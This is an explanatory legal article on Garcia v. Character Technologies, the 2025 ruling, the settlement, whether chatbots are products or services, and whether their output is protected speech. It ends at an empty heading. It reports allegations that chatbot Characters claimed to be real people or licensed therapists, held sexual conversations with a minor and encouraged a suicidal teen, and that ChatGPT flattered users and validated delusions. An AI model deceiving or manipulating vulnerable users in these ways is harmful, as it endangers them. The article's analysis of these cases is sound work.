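# Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

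## The lawsuit, the 2025 ruling and the settlement

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida who had spent more than ten months talking to chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app he used, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let most of the suit go forward. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before trial.

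A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. The ones in this case run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and the text the model produces in reply is its output. When Garcia sued, American courts had no settled legal category for chatbots. The category matters because a company that sells a defective product can owe damages however careful it was, while a company that provides a service generally owes them only if it was careless. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and that protection can defeat a claim for damages altogether.

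### The facts alleged

The facts below come from Garcia's complaint, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) retold them in its order of 21 May 2025. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked as engineers at Google on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, opened to the public about a year later. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model and brought both founders back to Google.

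Users of the app talk to "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals, or make their own. The Characters write like people on a messaging app, with stutters and an occasional "uhm", and an ellipsis appears while the user waits for a reply. According to the complaint, many Characters insisted that they were real people when a user asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages twelve and up.

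Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He talked to Characters posing as a teacher and as a licensed therapist, but mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys Character. He quit the junior varsity basketball team, spent more time alone in his bedroom and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the cause.

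On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys Character and died by suicide. (The order misprints the year of his death as 2025, but Garcia had already sued in October 2024.) Garcia alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him, and that the companies had built and sold something they knew to be dangerous to children.

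Garcia filed the suit on 22 October 2024 and amended it on 9 November, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Tech Policy Press, which tracks such suits, lists several claims, including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Garcia also sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, but told the court at a hearing in April 2025 that she wished to drop the company from the case.

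### Strict liability, negligence and the motion to dismiss

Product liability law holds those who make or sell a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. Garcia alleged two kinds of defect. The first was a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's plan that is present in every copy. Her examples included the Characters' human mannerisms and the absence of any check on users' ages. The second was failure to warn users of a danger that the maker should have disclosed.

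JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) defines strict liability as liability without proof of negligence or ill intent. The plaintiff must still prove that there was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A negligence claim does not require a product, but the plaintiff must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A plaintiff who cannot predict how a court will classify a chatbot therefore has good reason to plead both, as Garcia did.

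The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues against strict liability for AI. He says it assumes courts can weigh all the consequences of imposing liability without fault, and that it would discourage companies from deploying systems that do more good than harm. His argument is about what the law should be, and it does not apply to the negligence claims.

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask a court to end a case at the start. At this stage the court hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. It assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and draws every reasonable inference in her favour, though it need not accept legal conclusions presented as facts. It then decides whether the allegations state a claim that is "plausible on its face".

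The order therefore does not prove any of the account above. When the judge described Sewell as addicted, she was repeating Garcia's allegation. The defendants had not yet had a chance to contest the allegations with evidence. On the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's data, for example, the judge noted that discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, "may reveal such to be untrue".

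### The ruling, claim by claim

Judge Anne C. Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims and let the others proceed. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment.

Both rulings were narrower than people often report. Conway declined to decide the First Amendment question for the defendants on an early motion, but she did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the defendants remained free to argue the point again later. Her product ruling concerned only one app and the claims about its design, so it did not establish that all chatbots are products.

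The design defect claims went forward on that basis. The negligence claim required a duty of care, and the defendants said they had owed Sewell none. Under Florida law, a person is not normally liable for another's suicide unless they have taken custody and control of that person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son, but argued that the company's control over the app should count instead. Conway observed that she had cited no authority for that.

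Conway instead based the duty on foreseeable risk. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later Florida decision adds that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew what could go wrong, and that Google's own employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway concluded that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, and therefore had a duty to reduce the risk or to see that others took sufficient precautions.

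This part of the order has had less attention than the product ruling, but it may matter as much to a company that runs a chatbot, because it does not depend on the chatbot being a product. The discussion is short, and Conway did not say which precautions would have been enough. Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants were careless and that their carelessness caused her son's death.

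The defendants argued that Garcia had not adequately alleged causation for her failure-to-warn claim. In Florida, a plaintiff loses such a claim if she never read the warning provided or already knew of the danger. The defendants said Garcia should also have alleged that she monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental controls, or routinely read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority that requires a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for further help had she known of its dangers. At a trial, the defence would surely have questioned Garcia closely about that claim.

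Under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a plaintiff must show a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. Garcia pointed to Characters that claimed to be real people and to others that presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Conway accepted both as properly alleged deception. But the act also requires that the deception harmed the person complaining. Conway noted that Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed the Characters were real, but not specifically that he believed the therapist Characters were licensed. The claim therefore rested more on the Characters' human-like design than on their false credentials.

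Negligence per se means that breaking a protective statute counts as negligence in itself. Garcia relied on a Florida criminal law against exposing children under sixteen to certain sexual conduct online. Neither side supported its assertions about whether the conversations fell under that law, and Conway let the claim stand. The ruling therefore gives other courts little guidance on whether a chatbot's output can breach such a statute.

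Unjust enrichment lets a plaintiff recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. The benefits here were Sewell's subscription fees and his personal data, which Garcia said the company used to hold his attention and improve its models. The defendants answered that he had received the premium features in return. Conway was not ready to say that those features were adequate compensation for the data, so the claim survived too.

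Conway dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts apply a demanding standard to this claim and typically require offensive physical contact, but Sewell and the Characters had interacted only on a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous enough, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia was not present. Conway did not allow Garcia to bring the claim again.

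Google remained a defendant. The founders also remained defendants for the time being, although they argued that a Florida court had no personal jurisdiction over them.

### The refused appeal and the settlement

When a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, the defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The defendant can ask the judge to certify the order for an early appeal, but the statute allows this only for important legal questions that leave real room for disagreement, and only if an early answer could end the case sooner. Google made such a request, and in June 2025 the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) filed a brief supporting it.

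The request for an immediate appeal covered the First Amendment ruling and the ruling that Google might have aided and abetted the harm. Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to advance the lawsuit, as Mealey's reported in *Family* (2025). Conway refused the request in July, partly because the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). No higher court therefore reviewed the order.

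In September 2025, Garcia testified in the Senate and attached Conway's order to her written testimony (Garcia, 2025). Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., is later listed with her as a plaintiff. One of the founders was still trying to leave the suit in December.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", according to the filing quoted in The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026). All the remaining defendants joined the settlement. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that they had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms.

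The court closed Garcia's case on the day of the notice and, as JURIST reported, gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. That period ran out in early April. On 10 April the court granted them more time, according to an order of 11 June (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026). The June order dealt with a side dispute, rejecting a law firm's claim to a share of the fees, and recorded neither a final judgment nor a reopening of the case. The settlement most likely held, but the order does not confirm it.

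The question gained some practical importance on 12 October 2026, when Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records. Families the company had not yet paid in full could be among its creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a blog report on the first court papers, found nothing in them about how the lawsuits would fare. The company gave legal costs as one cause of its failure, but they can hardly have been the only one. According to the chief executive's declaration, cited in the same report, the company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) notes that the company had already barred users under eighteen from back-and-forth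 conversation with its chatbots after the lawsuits.

### The order in other courts

A trial judge's order binds only the parties to the case, so other judges, even in the same courthouse, may follow it or ignore it. If the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit had taken the early appeal, its reading of the First Amendment would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Florida's supreme court makes the final decision on what counts as a product or when a duty of care arises under that state's law, and other states have their own law.

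The early stage of the case weakens the order further. Conway could have changed her mind after seeing evidence, and she came close to saying so about the speech question. The order still has persuasive authority, which means lawyers can cite it and judges can adopt its reasoning if they find it sound. Conway herself drew on such authority in her product ruling. She used a Florida trial court's decision about the Lyft app and a recommendation, from a suit against the dating app Grindr, that the court never adopted because the parties ended the case first.

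## Whether a chatbot is a product or a service

Garcia's strict liability claims required Character.AI to be a product, and the defendants said it was a service. Garcia objected to this "all or nothing" approach, arguing that the app might have some aspects of a service and still have many of a product. Judge Conway came close to that position. She separated Garcia's allegations about the app's design from those about its content, rather than labeling the app as a whole.

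### The judge's reasoning

Florida law offered little guidance on what counts as a product. In 1976 the Florida Supreme Court adopted its strict liability rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law that courts often follow. The rule covers a "product" but doesn't define the term, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in its order. The Restatement's examples are all solid objects, including a car, a water heater and a chair. A later edition, which Judge Conway quoted in a footnote, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It adds that electricity and other things can count if people distribute and use them similarly enough to tangible property.

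When deciding whether strict liability applies in a new situation, the Florida Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what courts elsewhere have decided. It has used that method to protect injured bystanders and to hold companies liable for defective goods they lease out. Conway described the method and went through other courts' decisions, but she never explained how the purposes of strict liability bear on a chatbot.

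Those decisions mostly agree that ideas, images and words are not products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court in Connecticut held that the game was not a product, because the harm came from the ideas it expressed. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim that games, films and internet material had led a consumer to kill. The court distinguished the physical container of an idea, such as a game cartridge, which can be a product, from what the container communicates, such as a violent story.

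Conway used *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court decision, to apply this to software. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. Lyft argued that its app was not a product. The court disagreed, reasoning that the ideas inside a tangible medium are not products but the medium that delivers them is. The plaintiff's claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it. Conway also drew support from the recommendation in the Grindr case, where the plaintiff objected to the app's lack of age detection and to a display that put the nearest users first.

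*Brookes* was an easier case than *Garcia* because a screen can distract a driver whatever words it shows, so the court could ignore the content. The harm that Garcia alleged depended on what the Characters wrote and how her son understood it. Conway did not discuss this difference, or that it is a little odd to call an app a tangible medium when the tangible thing is the phone.

### Sorting Garcia's allegations

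Conway classed the sexual conversations and the Characters' remarks about suicide as content. She classed as design the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the Characters' human mannerisms.

The allegation about the missing age check is the most clearly about design. An age check works before the user types anything, and an engineer could add one without reading any conversation. A reporting tool is nearly as easy to classify as design, although users would need it only because of what the Characters write. The missing filter for indecent content is harder to classify, because building one requires deciding what is indecent. But Garcia complained that users had no such control, and the company could have offered one while leaving the same conversations open to adults.

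Human mannerisms are the hardest features to classify as design or content. Conway treated them as design because the company had programmed the Characters to use them. But a stutter or an "uhm" is text that reaches the user in the same way as the rest of the output. The typing ellipsis is easier to classify as design because it is part of the interface. A Character's insistence that it is a real person is close to pure content, because the problem is what the sentence means. One could sort these features by asking whether the company can remove them everywhere without ruling out any particular statement. The ellipsis and the stutter would then count as design, and the claim to be human probably would not. A jury would have needed a test like this, but Conway did not offer one.

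Conway wrote that Sewell may have come to harm through his conversations, but that those conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Without that link to design, the claims would probably have failed, since the immediate cause of the harm was content. Taken literally, though, the reasoning is too broad. It would also apply to *Wilson*, where the player saw violent scenes only because designers had built the game that way. Conway narrowed it by holding that the app is a product only "so far as" the claims arise from defects in it.

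The step also has a factual weakness. The app was rated for ages twelve and up, so an age check alone would have let Sewell in. It could have helped him only if the company had also raised its age limit or given minors a different version of the app. At trial, Garcia would have had to identify a safer design and show that it would have changed the outcome.

Some lawyers have since described the ruling more broadly than Conway wrote it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents Garcia's claims as being about the chatbot's architecture and operation rather than individual messages, but Conway found both kinds of allegation in the complaint. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see a "switch in mindset from service to product" in *Garcia* and similar decisions, a view that is hard to reconcile with the California rulings below.

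### The case for a product

Garcia's best argument, which Conway left out, is about the purpose of strict liability. *The platform is the product*, an article on SCOCAblog, makes this argument about social media. Strict liability developed because mass production had separated makers from buyers. A buyer could no longer judge whether a product was sound, and often had no contract with the manufacturer. Proving negligence meant finding a careless act somewhere in a long production process. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been negligent, because it could anticipate the dangers and insure against them, while the injured person might face ruin.

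Most of this fits a chatbot. By November 2024, people had downloaded Character.AI more than ten million times from the Apple and Google app stores, according to Garcia's complaint. No employee writes the replies. Users cannot inspect the model or know how it will behave after months of conversation. Garcia alleged that even the Characters users make depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, so the company kept control of the features that mattered.

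The SCOCAblog article argues that an algorithm can be a product even though it may show each person something different, because the company gives everyone the same algorithm. It compares the algorithm to a hammer, which is a product whether the buyer uses it to build a house or hang a picture.

A hammer is a poor comparison for a chatbot because a hammer does not compose anything. A chatbot's replies vary because the company built it to vary them. But this may make the product argument stronger for chatbots than for social media. Other people write most of the Instagram posts that might harm a user, so Instagram's owner can argue that its design is separate from their words. A chatbot company cannot attribute replies that flatter or encourage a distressed user to a third party, because its own software generates them.

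The article's point about distance between maker and user applies less well here. Sewell was a paying subscriber, so he had a more direct relationship with Character Technologies than the buyer of a soft drink has with the bottler. The company could also change the app at any time after he downloaded it. Both facts make Character.AI look more like a service. But nobody at the company gave him the individual attention that people ordinarily pay for when they hire a doctor or a lawyer.

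### The case for a service

The simplest argument that a chatbot is a service is that the company sells nothing anyone can touch. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says Conway should have held that intangible things are never products, because product liability applies to movable physical goods. This would at least give companies a clear rule. But the later Restatement accepts electricity as a product in some settings, though it is hardly a physical good in the ordinary sense. Electricity carries no message, however, so its treatment does not settle whether software that writes is a product.

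In May 2026, Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A manufacturer can test a batch of identical kettles for a shared flaw, but two people can open the same chatbot and get replies with nothing in common. However, a plaintiff can target a tendency that shows up across many conversations, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and both sides can test for it. Google's argument is stronger against a claim based on one bad reply.

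Goldman mainly objects to the distinction between design and content, which he calls "illusory". He argues that nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does, and that this app produces ideas and expression. He adds that the design is also part of the developer's expression. He made the same objection to the earlier social media rulings.

Goldman is right that the two are connected. But people describe defects in most products in terms of what the products contain. A medicine bottle needs a child-resistant cap because of the pills, but a complaint about the cap is not a complaint about the pills. An age check works in much the same way. Goldman's objection is much stronger against the human mannerisms, where the alleged defect consists largely of words. A court could accept it there and still let the claim about age checks go forward.

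Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. That claim proved too broad. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The Court did not decide what a state may require of a general chatbot, but its ruling means that the First Amendment does not forbid all online age requirements.

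### The social media rulings

Courts already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products when Conway ruled, and they still do. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a California court called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", although it did not consider Facebook's recommendation algorithms separately. Later that year, the federal judge handling the national litigation over social media addiction assessed the platforms feature by feature rather than as a whole, and allowed product claims over the features she found comparable to tangible property. Conway cited both decisions, and her approach is closer to the federal judge's.

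*K.G.M. v. Meta* is the most important test so far of whether a suit over harmful design can succeed without product liability claims. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addictive designs that led to depression, self-harm and eating disorders. The California trial court threw out their four product liability claims before trial. According to SCOCAblog, the court said that people cannot touch a social media platform, and that they use platforms too differently for the usual tests of a defect to work. It thought negligence "better suited" to regulating the new technology. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users.

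The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win a case about addictive design without strict liability, though it sets no rule for other courts and the jury never considered whether a platform is a product. It weakens the claim in the SCOCAblog article that without the risk of strict liability, companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive, because the risk of losing a negligence trial is also an incentive.

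Other California courts have reached different conclusions. In *Neville v. Snap*, parents alleged that Snapchat's design had helped drug dealers reach children who then died from fentanyl. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at the outset. But a federal court applying California law held, with little discussion, that Snapchat was not a product. Courts have also split over Uber. Two California courts found that the app's dominant purpose was to provide transport, which is a service, while a federal court compared the app to a household appliance.

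The reasoning in the two California Uber decisions would not transfer easily to chatbots. An Uber passenger uses the app to order a car, but a Character.AI user wants the conversation itself, and the software supplies all of it.

### The chatbot cases since *Garcia*

Most of the lawsuits that could test Conway's approach concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (JCCP 5431), combined twelve suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties and recommended that one judge in San Francisco handle them. It also paused challenges to the complaints until the new judge was in place. The court was deciding only whether to combine the cases, so the words "Product Liability" in the title do not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

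Two of the firms behind the request had also brought Garcia's suit, and they had clearly learned from it. They attributed the harm to features of ChatGPT: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm the user's emotions, pressure to keep the conversation going, and availability at all hours. They said the eight cases they first asked to combine all involved the same version of the same product.

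Under Conway's approach, the memory and round-the-clock availability count as design features. Sycophancy, the habit of affirming users, raises the same difficulty as the mannerisms in *Garcia*. It results from OpenAI's training, but users encounter it only as words, and whether a reply is sycophantic depends on what the user wrote. Sycophancy matters more to these cases than the stutter did to *Garcia*, so the San Francisco judge may have to address a question that Conway could leave undecided.

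*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the group. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day. They mainly allege that it made false claims about safety, which they should be able to prove regardless of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

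*Lyons v. OpenAI* raises the question in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. The claims include strict liability and negligence. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case or pause it in favour of the state suit over the mother's death, which is part of the San Francisco group. He refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He doubted that the state case would resolve everything, partly because OpenAI might have known of one danger but not the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, so a state judge and a federal judge may answer that question separately about the same conversations.

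The closest test of Conway's reasoning is in Florida, where OpenAI asked a federal court in October 2026 to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. One plaintiff, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, had separately told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, Law360 reported.

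OpenAI could win these cases without any court holding that chatbots in general are services. If the shooter used facts that ChatGPT gave him, the harm came from information, and even Conway would not have treated information as a product. Under her approach, the plaintiffs' best argument is that the design lacked something, such as a way to detect and stop a conversation about planning an attack.

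None of these courts appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026, and people are still bringing the claims. In a suit that reached federal court in California in November, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their thirteen-year-old daughter in a suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

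### What a plaintiff loses if only negligence remains

Carelessness is hard to prove with a language model because nobody at the company wrote the reply that did the harm. The plaintiff has to find a careless decision in the training, the testing or the choice to release, and she usually needs the company's internal documents to do it. Some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs already allege that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review.

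How much a plaintiff loses if a chatbot is not a product also depends on how the state defines a defect. California uses two tests. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and considers whether a safer one was feasible. A jury in a negligence case would hear much of the same evidence, so the loss is modest. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, however careful the maker was. The estate in *Lyons* wrote its complaint with this test in mind, alleging that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions. If the chatbot is not a product, the estate cannot win on that argument alone.

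Strict liability can also apply to companies other than the one that made the mistake. In *Bolger v. Amazon*, a California appeals court applied the state's rule to every business in the chain that brings consumer goods to the buyer. Garcia's theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI likewise depended on Character.AI being a product. To prove negligence, she would have had to show that each defendant was careless.

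A failure-to-warn claim is less affected because a plaintiff can bring it in negligence. But she must then prove that the company owed a duty, and other judges may not find one as readily as Conway did. In one of the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge accepts that argument, the negligence claim could end before anyone examines how ChatGPT was built or what OpenAI knew about it.

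## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

Even a valid negligence claim could fail if the First Amendment protects the words that caused the harm. The defendants argued that the amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because the Characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. The amendment restrains only the government, but courts also apply it to private lawsuits because an award of damages can suppress speech as effectively as a statute.

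### Judge Conway's two steps

Conway first asked whose rights were at stake. She noted in a footnote that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights, and Character Technologies relied on its users' rights rather than its own. A party to a lawsuit can normally assert other people's rights only if it has a close relationship with them and something hinders them from protecting those rights themselves. But courts relax the rule for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a beer seller to challenge, on young men's behalf, an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at eighteen but made men wait until twenty-one. Conway treated the company like the beer seller because Garcia wanted to restrict its distribution of the app.

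The comparison is a little awkward because the company was invoking its customers' rights against one customer's family. But its other users had an interest in keeping the app, and nobody else in the case would have defended that interest.

This step only allowed the company to make its argument. It still had to show that the output was speech, and Conway said the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the Characters to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people talking on social media, but Conway found that they had not explained how a chatbot resembles those protected media.

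She took her standard from two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It reasoned that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts, the Court said that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts into its own feed.

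Conway was too quick to dismiss the comparison with *Brown*. Like the games in that case, Character.AI has characters and dialogue, and the user takes part in the story. In its brief supporting an early appeal, FIRE (2025) called the resemblance self-evident and pointed out that Sewell was talking to an imitation of a television character. The more serious difference is that nobody wrote what the Daenerys Character said to Sewell, whereas the games' dialogue was written by people.

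### Justice Barrett's question

Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*. If a company decides to exclude posts that support some position, and its engineers write an algorithm to delete them, the algorithm carries out a human choice. But another algorithm might show each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Or the owners might tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a language model to determine which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice.

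Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the AI example. That view is understandable, because the company built and trained the model but no employee chose or approved its replies. However, Conway gave the comparison only one sentence, and Barrett had been discussing tools that sort other people's posts, not software that writes. Barrett also wrote only for herself. As FIRE stressed, she said that the constitutional position "might" be different and left her questions open.

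Conway did not treat them as settled law either. She ended by citing another Florida federal judge, who had declined to dismiss allegations at an early stage because there was no binding authority and other courts disagreed.

### The case for protection

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) starts from listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because the law burdened the recipients' rights. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscene books, because he would stock fewer books of every kind and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that liability for chatbot output would also leave people with less to read.

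Massaro and Norton made a version of this argument before ChatGPT existed, in a 2016 paper called *Siri-ously?*, according to *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026), which revisits their work.

FIRE puts more weight on the developer's choices. Engineers select the training text, reward some replies over others and fine-tune the model until it produces what they want. FIRE compares this to *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a Boston parade could exclude a gay group, because the choice of marchers affected the parade's message. Barthold adds the example of Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and the company changed its approach.

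FIRE faulted Conway for overlooking developers' rights, but conceded in a footnote to its brief that the defendants had raised only their users' rights. FIRE's argument is also risky for developers. It treats Garcia's allegation that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every Character as an admission that the output expresses human choices, but a jury could hold the company responsible for what the Characters said on the basis of the same allegation.

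Supporters of protection also warn that without it, governments could control what chatbots say. FIRE asks whether a state could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from accounts of history. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, the law professor Jane Bambauer credits her colleague Eugene Volokh with a similar example, in which Florida bars ChatGPT from criticising the governor. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) also argues that a ruling against protection would deter companies from developing generative AI.

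A law against criticising the governor would surely be unconstitutional, but a court could strike it down without also protecting companies from every lawsuit over a chatbot's replies. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even when the government may ban a category of speech, such as fighting words, it generally cannot single out some of that speech because it dislikes the idea expressed. These examples are therefore a good reason not to declare all output unprotected, but they do not show that Garcia's claims should fail.

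### Whether speech needs a human speaker

Garcia argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something, a requirement she took from the test courts apply to symbolic acts such as flag burning. The defendants objected that the test is for conduct, not words. Conway agreed, but reasoned that if courts use the test to see whether conduct is enough like speech, then speech itself must be expressive. This is a weak reason to doubt that ordinary sentences are speech, since courts do not usually apply any such test to them.

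A better argument for Garcia's position is in a passage that the order quotes only as background. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and colleagues observed that people readily assume that text in a language they know is a message from someone accountable for it. With a chatbot, that assumption can be false. If nobody at the company holds the view a Character expressed, or even knew of it, making the company pay for the reply does not punish anyone for an opinion.

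Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. He thinks some human choice at any point in producing the work is enough, and that courts should then ask only whether the result is expressive. But Pollock looked at the canvas before he showed it to anyone, whereas no one at Character Technologies read the chatbot's replies before Sewell did. Barthold's rule would also protect a satnav's directions as readily as a novel, so a court could not use it to decide how much protection either deserves.

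The argument from listeners' rights avoids this problem, because a reader can learn from a text no matter who or what produced it. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Barthold, who now works for NetChoice, pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights. But Aristotle and the people who wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* meant what they wrote. These precedents protect readers of human writing, and a court would have to extend them to cover text that no person composed.

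Courts will probably take that step. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election or a disease has much the same interest in the answer as someone who opens an encyclopaedia, and it would be strange if the government could freely censor the chatbot but not the encyclopaedia. The other two panellists also thought the First Amendment was relevant. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the speech interests belong particularly to users, but that First Amendment protection has never been absolute. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not.

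As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled definitively on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The closest recent ruling concerns social media feeds. In August a federal judge in San Jose again refused to block a California law that bars companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), he treated a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the idea that a company speaks when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one.

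The ruling fits Barrett's suggestion about algorithms that show people what they will like. Barthold complains that other judges, including a federal appeals court in 2025, have also treated Barrett's questions as if they were answers. But a chatbot does more than choose among posts, because its replies have content of their own, even when they tell users what they want to hear. Bambauer points out that a superhero film is still speech even if the studio made it only because audiences would pay for it. Her example is a convincing answer to the claim that catering to an audience removes protection, although people write and direct the film.

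### Negligence and the older suicide cases

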